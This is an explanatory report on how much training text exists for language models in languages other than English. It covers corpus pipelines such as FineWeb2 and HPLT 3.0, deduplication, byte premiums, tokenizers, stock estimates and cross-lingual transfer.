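# How much AI training text exists in languages other than English

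## How is the text available in a language counted?

A large language model learns to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and the program that splits text into them is a tokenizer. Developers count tokens because the quantity of text is one of the main limits on what a model can learn. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, put the training data of recent frontier models at tens of trillions of tokens. Anyone who wants a model to work well in Polish or Swahili therefore has to ask how much text exists in that language.

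Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that has been saving copies of web pages since 2007. The archive grows by crawls, each a new pass over part of the web. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, or 363 tebibytes (about 400 trillion bytes). Only a small part of a crawl is writing. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2020) reports 24 trillion bytes of plain text in the February 2019 crawl. Published figures nearly always count a corpus, which is a collection of text prepared for training, rather than the stock, which is all the text of a given kind that exists and could be collected. The figures therefore depend on what the builders of the corpus kept.

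### From a web page to a corpus

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it reports the effect of almost every step. The team started with 96 web crawls made between 2013 and April 2024 and ended with 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 language-script pairs. A language-script pair is a language in one writing system, so Uzbek in Cyrillic and Uzbek in Latin letters count as two. English is not included, because the team worked with the roughly 60% of documents that had failed the English test for an earlier corpus, FineWeb.

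The number of tokens counted in a language depends partly on how text is extracted from web pages. Common Crawl stores each page as code, which includes menus, adverts and cookie notices. After a blocklist has removed adult sites, a program called Trafilatura tries to extract only the main text. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version of each page, but that version keeps a lot of menu text. Almeida and colleagues got about 100 billion tokens per crawl when they took all the text on the Portuguese pages, and 45 billion when they used Trafilatura. *SWEb* (2024), which describes a corpus for the Scandinavian languages, compares whole pipelines. On the same input pages, the SWEb pipeline produced 60% more tokens than FineWeb's, though that gap reflects filtering and deduplication as well as extraction.

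The next step is to identify the language. The GlotLID classifier uses the sequences of characters in the recipe to predict the most probable of some 1,880 languages, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The builders then discard documents with low scores. Earlier corpora each applied a single cut-off to all languages. The cut-off was 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100, which was produced with Wenzek and colleagues' pipeline.

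A fixed cut-off is a problem because the score depends on the language as well as the document. If a language has a close relative, the classifier has trouble telling the two apart and gives even good text a middling score. Penedo and colleagues tested a range of cut-offs on nine languages, training a small model on the text that remained each time. The table shows the tested cut-off closest to 0.7 and how much text it removed, next to the cut-off that FineWeb2 uses.

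| Language | Tested cut-off closest to 0.7 | Text removed | Cut-off in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.750 | 2.5% | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.800 | 2.7% | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.700 | 3.0% | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.704 | 5.0% | 0.88 |
| French | 0.723 | 10.0% | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 0.701 | 25.0% | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.714 | 25.0% | 0.68 |
| Swahili | 0.544 | 70.0% | 0.30 |

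A cut-off of 0.7 barely touches Arabic, while 0.544 already removes 70% of Swahili. (mC4 and CC-100 used other classifiers, so these percentages illustrate the problem and do not measure what those two corpora lost.) FineWeb2 sets the cut-off separately for each language:

$$\max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \mathrm{Med}(X)-\sigma(X)\}\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of scores of all documents with that language's label, $\mathrm{Med}$ is the median and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The cutoff is one standard deviation below the median, but never above 0.9 or below 0.3. For Arabic it is 0.88. About half of the material with a Swahili label scored under 0.186, so the cutoff for Swahili is the minimum, 0.3, which still removes 64% of the material.

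The Swahili models' average benchmark score rose from 8.8% with no cut-off to 10.9% at 0.3 and 11.6% at 0.544, which suggests that much of the discarded 64% was noise or had the wrong label. A cut-off of 0.7 was too strict for Hindi, where the best results came between 0.48 and 0.56, and too lenient for Arabic, where they came near 0.9. The formula missed the best range for two of the nine languages, Hindi and Chinese. It is still hard to tell how well any classifier does on real web pages in most languages, because Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a new benchmark for this, covers only 109.

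Filtering removes documents that look like poor text. FineWeb2 keeps a Swahili recipe only if it has at least 50 words, contains at least two very common Swahili words, and doesn't repeat itself too much or consist mostly of symbols. The team tuned many of the limits to each language because average word length, for example, differs a lot between Chinese and German. The three groups of rules they adopted, measured separately, removed an average of 40%, 47% and 26% of the data across the nine test languages. Other rules would give a different count. On Portuguese, Almeida and colleagues found that one well-known set of rules removed about 20% of documents and another removed about 43%. For small languages, FineWeb2 adds a final filter to remove documents with the wrong language label.

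### Repeated pages

Websites copy one another, and Common Crawl repeatedly collects many of the same pages. Deduplication removes the repeats, either within each crawl or across all crawls at once.

Suppose a 500-token recipe appears on a website and on a mirror of that site, and three crawls each capture both pages. That makes six copies, or 3,000 tokens. A 400-token news item appears only in the last crawl, which brings the raw total to 3,400 tokens. Per-crawl deduplication keeps one copy of the recipe from each crawl plus the news item, for a total of 1,900 tokens. Global deduplication keeps one copy of the recipe and the news item, for a total of 900 tokens.

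The gap is wider with 96 crawls than with three. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports about 36 trillion tokens of English after basic filtering. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion, and deduplicating all of them together left 4 trillion. Both runs used MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of five-word sequences, to look for documents that are at least 75% alike.

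Models trained on the smaller set did little better than models trained on the data with all its repeats, while those trained on the 20 trillion tokens did clearly better. To find out why, the team looked at a crawl from 2013. Global deduplication had removed about 90% of it, since good pages tend to reappear in later crawls, and much of what remained was adverts and lists of keywords. So the team released FineWeb with each crawl deduplicated separately, at 15 trillion tokens after further filtering. This is sensible for training, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much distinct English text there is. Other English corpora have the same problem. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that DCLM, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, would shrink to 1.0 trillion under global deduplication.

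FineWeb2, by contrast, uses global deduplication within each language. The corpus includes a count of how many copies each surviving document had, so that anyone who trains on it can repeat the more promising documents up to ten times. FineWeb's total for English and FineWeb2's totals for other languages therefore follow different rules, and comparing them directly exaggerates the lead of English, perhaps by a factor of around five if the English experiment is a guide.

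The order of the steps also affects the count. Wenzek and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs before identifying the language, because pages in many languages carry English cookie warnings that cause the classifier to mislabel them. This increased the number of documents identified as being in languages other than English, with the largest gains for small languages.

### Pages, documents, words, bytes and tokens

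Even for a finished corpus, the size depends on the unit counted. Pages are the crudest unit, since Common Crawl captures some addresses and some content more than once. Documents are what remains of the pages after processing, and they range from a few lines to a whole book. Counting words requires a program to split the text in languages such as Burmese, Thai and Chinese, which don't reliably mark where one word ends. For many smaller languages, Penedo and colleagues had to use a program made for a related language.

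Different units can rank two languages in opposite orders. In FineWeb2, Burmese has more gigabytes of text than Afrikaans (12.35 against 7.69), but Afrikaans has more documents (2.0 million against 1.6 million) and nearly twice as many words (1.6 billion against 0.85 billion).

This is mostly because of how computers store writing. Under UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in a non-Latin script takes two or more. A text's size also depends on how many characters it has. A Chinese character takes several bytes but carries more meaning than a letter, so a Chinese text needs fewer characters.

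Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, combine the two effects in one number, the byte premium. This is the number of bytes a language needs to express some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. They measured it with parallel texts, which are translations of the same material. Their main source was NLLB, a collection of matched segments in 188 languages. They calculated the average byte ratio for each of 2,656 language pairs, then fitted one value per language to match these ratios as closely as possible. Two further sources, a set of translated sentences in 204 languages and the Bible in 1,027, brought the total to 1,155 languages.

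At least 763 of those values must be based on the Bible alone, which is not typical of web text. The choice of source seems to have a limited effect, since premiums from different sources correlate at above 0.9 for languages covered by more than one. Even 100 lines of text per language pair give nearly the same values as the full collection. Most languages in Latin script have premiums between 1.0 and 1.3, while the premium is 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi, 4.34 for Georgian and 5.10 for Burmese.

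Dividing a text's size by its language's premium gives the equivalent size in English. One gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English (1 ÷ 4.34). FineWeb2's 12.35 gigabytes of Burmese are equivalent to about 2.4 gigabytes (12.35 ÷ 5.10). Afrikaans has a premium of only 1.04, so its 7.69 gigabytes become 7.4, about three times the Burmese figure. After this adjustment, Afrikaans has more text than Burmese, as it does when words or documents are counted.

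The conversion applies only to uncompressed text. Compression removes much of the difference between scripts, reducing a premium of 4.0 to roughly 1.7. The conversion is easy to misapply because download sizes are often compressed. FineWeb2's Danish text is 151 gigabytes in the paper's table, but the training files on its Hugging Face download page, *fineweb-2*, take up 70.6 gigabytes.

The byte premium is well supported as a way to adjust for content, but it is less clear whether adjusted bytes also better predict what a model learns. Arnett and colleagues tried to predict the benchmark scores of ten multilingual models in 22 languages from each language's share of the training data, with and without the adjustment. The adjusted shares predicted the scores somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Many other things affect those scores, so the test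 was probably too weak to settle the question.

Text can also be counted in tokens, the unit in which developers usually state their needs. A tokenizer builds a limited vocabulary from sample text. A language with a small share of that sample gets few entries of its own, so the tokenizer splits its words into fragments. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, found this even among 13 low-resource languages. Tigrinya text needed 2.61 tokens per word with a shared tokenizer, compared with 1.85 with one trained only on Tigrinya.

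The differences can be far larger between the tokenizers of well-known models. Penedo and colleagues ran several of them over the same Telugu Wikipedia text. Llama 3's tokenizer was the least efficient of these three on Telugu, producing 10.11 tokens per word, compared with 3.51 for Gemma's and 2.10 for Bloom's. On English, all three produced between 1.31 and 1.42. If the 891 million words of Telugu in FineWeb2 split at the same rates as the Wikipedia text, they amount to about 9.0 billion tokens for Llama 3, 3.1 billion for Gemma and 1.9 billion for Bloom.

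## How many tokens does each language have?

Common Crawl publishes the language shares of its crawls, which cover more of the web than any one training corpus does. These shares are crude. A program called CLD2 identifies up to three languages on each HTML page, out of the 160 it can recognise (Common Crawl, 2024). The published table counts only the first, so it gives shares of pages rather than tokens. A language outside the 160 has no row of its own.

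English has 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages for the March 2026 crawl, including German at 5.98%, Japanese at 5.72%, Chinese at 4.99%, Spanish at 4.66%, French at 4.61%, Portuguese at 2.53%, Polish at 2.04%, Czech at 1.15% and Indonesian at 1.10%. The list doesn't include Russian, which *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts at 6.5%, ahead of German. Italian, Dutch and Vietnamese each have more than 1%, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

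Below these, the shares fall quickly and have little to do with the number of speakers. Hindi has about 0.2%, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a paper on a dataset for Indian languages. Gujarati, Marathi, Telugu, Urdu and Swahili each have less than 0.1%. Tamil, with about 85 million speakers, has 0.049% of pages, and Tagalog, with about 80 million, has 0.010%. In a crawl the size of October 2026's (2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl), Tagalog's share would be roughly 216,000 pages.

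Burkert and colleagues point out that Tagalog's share is low partly because people in the Philippines mostly use English online. They also warn that CLD2 probably misses pages in smaller languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, so the true shares of those languages are likely somewhat higher. Even so, across the languages they tested, models' translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the page share.

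Page shares are a poor guide to the amount of text, though. Turkish has nearly twice as many pages as Persian in the July crawl, but the two languages have about the same number of words in FineWeb2 (42 billion and 40 billion). Persian documents there average 675 words and Turkish ones 441. Turkish also expresses more in each word, so even the word counts are not quite comparable. The corpora themselves are a better guide to the amount of text.

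### Quantities in FineWeb2

CC-100 and mC4, the two oldest widely used multilingual corpora, were small in the languages where text is scarce. Penedo and colleagues wanted to train comparison models on 30 billion tokens per language, but neither corpus had enough Hindi to do this without a lot of repetition, and both were also short of Telugu and Swahili. Each corpus was also limited to the languages its classifier could recognise, which was 107 for mC4 and 176 for CC-100, far fewer than FineWeb2's classifier can recognise.

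The table gives FineWeb2's figures for 16 languages.

| Language | Words (billions) | Documents (millions) | Size (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 588.6 | 699.1 | 5,820 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 543.5 | 636.1 | 2,420 |
| German | 262.3 | 496.0 | 1,510 |
| Spanish | 261.5 | 441.3 | 1,320 |
| French | 220.7 | 360.1 | 1,110 |
| Dutch | 74.6 | 147.3 | 398 |
| Turkish | 41.9 | 95.1 | 285 |
| Persian | 39.7 | 58.8 | 305 |
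| Standard Arabic | 32.8 | 62.0 | 294 |
| Hindi | 11.2 | 22.1 | 121 |
| Bengali | 6.2 | 15.2 | 87 |
| Tamil | 1.9 | 5.5 | 37 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Gujarati | 0.93 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Swahili | 0.57 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Amharic | 0.24 | 0.43 | 2.5 |

Just six languages (Russian, Chinese, German, Japanese, Spanish and French) make up about two thirds of the corpus's 20 terabytes. Russian alone accounts for 29%, although counting in bytes overstates its lead.

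Converting these words into tokens requires a tokenizer and some guesswork. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for several of FineWeb2's languages, using the tokenizer of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Dividing these by the word counts gives about 1.3 tokens per word for Spanish and French, 1.9 for Czech and Ukrainian, and 2.4 for Finnish. If Russian has the same ratio as Ukrainian, FineWeb2 has about 1.1 trillion tokens of Russian. Hindi and Swahili are harder to estimate. If both have ratios between those of English (about 1.4 with an earlier Gemma tokenizer) and Telugu (3.5), FineWeb2 has 16 to 39 billion tokens of Hindi and 0.8 to 2 billion of Swahili.

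Russian has very roughly 50 times as much text as Hindi, and Hindi has about 20 times as much as Swahili. The gap between Russian and Hindi is more surprising, given how many people speak Hindi.

### Text per speaker

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) estimates that Dutch has 24.4 million speakers, so FineWeb2 contains about 3,060 Dutch words per speaker. Hindi has well over 300 million native speakers, and its figure is fewer than 40 words per speaker, lower by a factor of at least 80. Ten of the main languages of India (Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Marathi, Malayalam, Gujarati, Telugu, Kannada and Punjabi) together have 28 billion words, a little over a third of the Dutch total.

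The contrast between Icelandic and Tamil is even starker. Their totals are almost equal, but Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has about 4,600 words per speaker, while Tamil has 23. This 200-fold gap is too large to explain by the fact that a Tamil word often means as much as several Icelandic words.

Languages spoken in richer countries can also have little text per speaker. Spanish, with 465 million speakers, has about 560 words for each, less than a fifth of the Dutch figure. This hardly matters to someone training a model, because what a model can learn depends on the total amount of text, and Spanish has a lot. The figure per speaker is mainly useful as a sign of how much people write online in their own language. It might also indicate where there is room for growth. If Hindi speakers published as much per person as Spanish speakers do now, Hindi would have at least 170 billion words.

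### Why HPLT 3.0 is larger

HPLT 3.0 comes from a European academic consortium and covers close to 200 language-script pairs. Like FineWeb2, it uses Common Crawl, but only 57 crawls, from 2014 to 2025. It also uses 3.3 petabytes of crawls that the Internet Archive, a digital library, made between 2012 and 2020. The raw web archives total 7.2 petabytes.

Oepen and colleagues ran the Gemma 3 tokenizer over all the corpora, so their counts are directly comparable. The next table gives the counts in billions of tokens and includes the previous version, HPLT 2.0, and MADLAD-400, a corpus Google released in 2023.

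| Language | MADLAD-400 | HPLT 2.0 | FineWeb2 | HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 254 | 471 | 329 | 658 |
| French | 269 | 379 | 292 | 584 |
| Czech | 50 | 95 | 67 | 126 |
| Norwegian | 22 | 42 | 53 | 52 |
| Basque | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| All languages except English | 2,700 | 7,200 | 4,900 | 13,000 |

For Spanish, French, Czech and Basque, HPLT 3.0 has about twice as much text as FineWeb2. Most of the difference comes from the number of documents. In French, for example, HPLT 3.0 has about two thirds more documents, and they are 19% longer on average. The extra documents presumably come from the Internet Archive and the newer crawls, though different filters must also contribute. Both teams extract text with Trafilatura, but Oepen and colleagues tuned its settings for HPLT 3.0, which could partly explain the longer documents.

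Looser deduplication is not the reason in these four languages. HPLT 3.0 removes repeats globally for most languages, as FineWeb2 does, whereas HPLT 2.0 removed them only within each crawl or collection. The average share of distinct text segments per language rose from 52% in HPLT 2.0 to 73% in HPLT 3.0. The French total still grew by more than half, helped by almost five times as much raw material from Common Crawl.

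The growth of the overall total, from 4.9 to 13 trillion tokens, is less trustworthy. To save computing time, the team kept per-crawl deduplication for English, Russian and Chinese. Russian and Chinese are the two largest languages in FineWeb2, and their totals in HPLT 3.0 count a repeated page again for every crawl it appears in. HPLT 3.0 has 1.9 times as much text as FineWeb2 in the nine languages that Oepen and colleagues list individually, all of which were deduplicated globally. For all languages other than English, the ratio is about 2.7. Other unlisted languages may explain some of the difference, but repeated Russian and Chinese pages probably account for much of it.

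Norwegian is an exception. It has about the same amount of text in both corpora and slightly fewer documents in HPLT 3.0, so more raw material evidently doesn't always produce more text after cleaning.

Developers who use only the highest-quality documents in HPLT 3.0 will have fewer tokens than the table suggests. Oepen and colleagues sorted the documents in each language into six quality levels and found that training on the higher levels can improve a model.

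### Wrong labels

Totals for individual languages also depend on correct labels, and classifiers can confuse closely related languages. FineWeb2 has 9.1 billion words of Bosnian but only 6.6 billion of Croatian, even though Bosnia and Herzegovina has 3.2 million people, many of whom call their language Croatian or Serbian. People who know Bosnian checked a random sample of the Bosnian documents in HPLT 3.0 and estimated that 66% to 75% were in another language, mostly Serbian. FineWeb2 uses a different classifier, so its error rate may be lower, but its Bosnian total is probably too high for the same reason.

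Wrong labels are rare for languages that are clearly distinct from others. The checkers who reviewed HPLT 3.0 estimated that no more than 1% of language labels were wrong for Czech, German, Japanese and Russian.

A few entries in FineWeb2 are implausible. Middle High German, which people wrote between about 1050 and 1500, has 506 million words in the corpus, nearly as many as Swahili. Much of this text must be mislabeled, because the surviving manuscripts contain far less.

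### Why the corpora cannot be added together

FineWeb2 has 67 billion tokens of Czech and HPLT 3.0 has 126 billion, but the two corpora overlap, so adding these figures counts some text twice. FineWeb2 started from every Common Crawl release available up to April 2024, which includes any crawl from before that date that went into HPLT 3.0. Only HPLT 3.0's later crawls and its material from the Internet Archive come from outside that set, and these contain many of the same websites. If we take the HPLT figure at face value, the two corpora together hold at least 126 billion distinct tokens of Czech but fewer than 193 billion.

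Combining sources can cause substantial double counting. In HPLT 2.0, which did not remove repeats across collections, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. In HPLT 3.0, it did so in only seven. The earlier release had probably included the same articles many times from different crawls.

Exact comparisons of pages don't reveal this kind of repetition. Common Crawl estimates that its monthly crawls share very little content, with an overlap about as small as the estimate's 1% error. Yet most of FineWeb's English text turned out to repeat from one crawl to another. The results probably differ because Common Crawl compares fingerprints of complete pages, and a fingerprint changes if a single advert or date changes, even when the article on the page stays the same.

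Corpora for a single language have the same problem. Mortazavi and colleagues review the text available in Persian and list a 2018 web corpus of 1.4 billion tokens (MirasText), a 2021 collection of blogs with 6.8 billion (hmBlogs) and a 2025 web-derived corpus with 72.9 billion (Matina). Each figure describes a separate attempt to collect Persian from the web, and some of the blogs may well be in Matina too. Taking the largest corpus as a minimum would be safer than adding the three.

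### Books, PDFs and other sources

All the large totals above are for text from ordinary web pages. FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 extract text from HTML, so they leave out PDFs, the format in which many governments, universities and publishers release their longest documents. Common Crawl saves some PDFs, but file types other than HTML make up only a small percentage of its archive, and it cuts off large files. The limit was 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since, which is still too low for many scanned books and reports. Separate collections, such as FinePDFs for PDFs and Common Corpus for public-domain and openly licensed text, are meant to fill these gaps.

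The older, specialised collections add little text by volume. In Persian, for example, Mortazavi and colleagues describe a corpus of literature from the ninth century to the twenty-first, with 9.1 million tokens of poetry. A collection of literary translations has about 12 million Persian words, and one of film subtitles has 3.7 million. Together they total roughly 25 million tokens and words, less than 0.1% of the Persian in FineWeb2.

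That comparison understates how much text books could supply, because researchers built these collections for particular purposes, such as machine translation or the study of style, and never tried to gather everything in print. Persian books certainly contain far more than 25 million words in total, since about 300 books of 80,000 words each would reach that number. The supply from books is limited because someone has to scan them, turn the images into accurate text and obtain the right to use it. Another reason to want books is variety. Mortazavi and colleagues note that news, blogs and general web pages can dominate a corpus while contracts, clinical notes, private conversation and regional usage remain rare, and crawling the same websites again would do little to change that.

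## How far does text in other languages extend the total supply?

Because the corpora overlap, the safest way to measure how much other languages add is to look at one corpus at a time. Dividing all the text in a corpus by its English text gives a multiplier, where 1.0 means other languages add nothing and 2.0 means they double the supply. The table shows Oepen and colleagues' counts of English and non-English text in four collections, in trillions of Gemma 3 tokens.

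| Corpus | English | Other languages | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 | 13 | 1.8 |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Much of the gap between 1.3 and 2.8 seems to come from deduplication. FineWeb's English text, unlike the text in FineWeb2, still includes pages repeated across crawls. If removing them cut its 17 trillion tokens to a fifth, as it did in the FineWeb team's experiment, 3.4 trillion would remain and the multiplier would rise to 2.4.

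HPLT 2.0 treats all languages alike, but HPLT 3.0 deduplicates most languages more strictly than English, Russian and Chinese. Between the two versions, English grew by a factor of 4, while the other languages together grew by a factor of only 1.8. A different mix of crawls may explain part of this difference, but the change in method also lowers the multiplier. If global deduplication shrank English, Russian and Chinese by the same factor, Russian and Chinese would keep their size relative to English and every other language would gain on it, so the multiplier would be above 1.8 whatever the factor was.

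A count made before deduplication supports the same conclusion. Penedo and colleagues report that about 40% of the documents they extracted from Common Crawl passed FineWeb's English test, which implies a multiplier of 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). The other 60% includes noise and machine translations of English pages. Many languages also need more tokens than English to express the same content. Still, 2.5 seems reasonable for ordinary web pages, and 1.3 is almost certainly too low.

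### Estimates of the whole stock

The best-known estimates of the total stock are meant to cover every language already, so it would be a mistake to apply this multiplier to them. They come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI on when developers would run short of public text written by people. The paper estimates that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens (95% interval 100 to 260 trillion) and that the indexed web, meaning all the pages that search engines list, holds 510 trillion (interval 130 to 2,100 trillion). Adding HPLT 3.0's 13 trillion non-English tokens to either figure would count that text twice.

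To estimate the size of the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean web corpus and looked up how many results Google reported for each. The median estimate was 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens (250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4). Simulating the uncertainty in each input gave a median of 510 trillion.

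Not all of that text is useful for training. They judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting a model much. Repeating good text during training partly makes up for the loss, and they assumed it could multiply the text's value by up to five. After both adjustments, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all at some point between 2026 and 2032.

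### How much of the web is in English?

All of this assumes that Google and Common Crawl cover a fair sample of the web, but published estimates of English's share differ widely. English accounts for about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl. It appears on 49.7% of websites with a known language, according to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* (2026). But *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only 20.08% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19.04%.

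Part of the disagreement is about what to count. W3Techs counts websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with a million. OBDILCI appears to count each language version of a site separately. If a shop's site had pages in English and six other languages, W3Techs would count it as one site using English, while OBDILCI would count it as one-seventh English.

Sites with several language versions could account for the whole difference between OBDILCI's and W3Techs' figures among popular sites. For the million most visited sites, OBDILCI reports an average of three language versions per site and an English share of 21.77%. About 65% of those sites would then have an English version (3 × 21.77%), which is higher than W3Techs' figure. For the whole web, the average is 1.6 versions per site, so only about 32% of sites would have an English version, which conflicts with W3Techs' figure.

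Much of the remaining disagreement is about Asian languages. OBDILCI estimates that Chinese makes up 19.04% of the whole web but 2.77% of the most visited sites. For Hindi, the figures are 3.77% and 0.75%. OBDILCI attributes these gaps to the list of popular sites, which favours European languages because of where its traffic rankings come from. Common Crawl could have a similar bias, since its crawler may not reach every country's websites equally well. But OBDILCI's figures for the whole web are estimates that depend heavily on how many speakers of each language are online, and people don't always write in their own language. Tagalog has 0.76% of pages in OBDILCI's estimate and 0.010% in Common Crawl. Filipinos often use English online, which probably explains much of that 76-fold gap, and a method based on speaker numbers would tend to miss this.

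Chinese is harder to judge because estimates of its share vary widely. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, puts it at 1.3% of web content, about a fifteenth of OBDILCI's figure. Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl, which is between the two estimates.

Villalobos and colleagues considered how a lower English share would change their estimate of the total. If the amount of English stays fixed and its share falls from 45% (the Common Crawl figure they used) to 20%, the total grows by a factor of 2.25 (45 ÷ 20). This would raise their estimate from 510 trillion tokens to about 1,150 trillion, still well inside their original interval. The argument seems right to me about the total, but the change matters more for other languages, because all of the additional text would be in those languages.

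### How much time the extra text buys

A developer's need for text has grown so fast that even a large addition doesn't last long. If training datasets grow by a factor $g$ each year, a supply $m$ times as large lasts longer by

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

Villalobos and colleagues estimated $g$ at 2.4, from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 3.7. The table shows the additional months at each rate, which are calculated from the published figures and are not Epoch AI forecasts.

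| Multiplier | Months at 2.4 times a year | Months at 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (FineWeb) | 4 | 2 |
| 1.8 (HPLT 3.0) | 8 | 5 |
| 2.5 (share of documents) | 13 | 8 |
| 2.8 (HPLT 2.0) | 14 | 9 |
| 5.0 (OBDILCI's 20% share) | 22 | 15 |

Even if OBDILCI is right and someone collects all that text, other languages extend an English-only supply by less than two years. Developers have already used up part of that extension, since nobody building a large general model today trains on English alone. The extension would last longer if growth slowed, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to happen after about 2030 as computing power became harder to expand.

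### Is a token in another language worth as much?

The table treats all tokens as interchangeable. Whether they are depends on cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language from training on text in another. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured this transfer with 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, using models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It measured success by loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

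They model the loss in a target language as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of data:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t;U_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i;U_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}};U_{\text{other}})$$

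The first term is text in the target language, which counts in full. The second covers up to three languages that often appear alongside it in training, each with its own transfer weight $\tau_i$. The third covers everything else. A weight of 0.1 means that ten tokens in the other language help as much as one in the target language, and a negative weight means that text in the other language does harm.

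The function $S$ handles repetition. $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads and $U$ the number of distinct tokens available:

$$S(D;U) = \begin{cases} D, & D \le U \\ U\left[1 + \dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right], & D > U \end{cases}$$

The first pass through the text counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. With $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, a billion tokens read four times are worth 2.55 billion tokens read once, and further repetition cannot raise that above 3 billion. In the experiments, returns diminished visibly for Hindi and Swahili, which had the least text of the six languages that Longpre and colleagues plotted.

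Adding separate transfer weights for the main partner languages raised the share of variation the formula explained from 66% to 82% in tests on language mixes it had not been fitted to, which suggests that the weights capture a real effect.

#### Pairs of languages

To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language. They then trained a second model on an even mix of the target and one other language, and recorded how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 84 billion, it had trained on the same 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. That result scores 0, and a positive score means the other language helped.

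The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. At −0.23, the mixed model needs 2.23 × 42 = 93.7 billion tokens, half of them (46.8 billion) in the target language and half in another. That is 11% more target-language text than a model trained on that language alone needs. In the effective-data formula, a score of −0.23 corresponds to a weight of about −0.10, and −0.39 to about −0.16.

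Averages hide a lot here. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. Belonging to the same language family helps as well as sharing a script, though the effect of script is larger. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Outside related pairs, one language helping another says little about whether the reverse is true. (The team measured only about 80 scores directly and predicted the rest from other training runs, so individual pairs deserve some caution.)

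#### Many languages at once

Text in another language may still be useful when the average score is negative, because two languages compete for a small model's limited capacity. Scores improved as models grew. Using a separate set of training runs with 4 to 50 languages, the team estimated the effects of capacity and data separately. They found that quadrupling the number of languages without reducing performance in any of them takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total.

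A model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in each of 10 languages, would need 2.8 billion parameters and 2.74 trillion tokens to cover 40 languages just as well. Training it would take about 3.8 times as much compute. Each language would need only 68.5 billion tokens, 31.5 billion fewer than each of the original 10 did, so transfer between languages does save text if the model is large enough.

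However, each original language needs only 31.5 billion fewer of its own tokens, while the text in all the other languages grows from 900 billion tokens to about 2.67 trillion, or roughly 56 additional foreign tokens for each one saved. This can still be worthwhile for someone who wants all 40 languages, because the same text serves them all. For someone who only cares about English and has run out of English text, repeating the best of it a few times looks much more promising.

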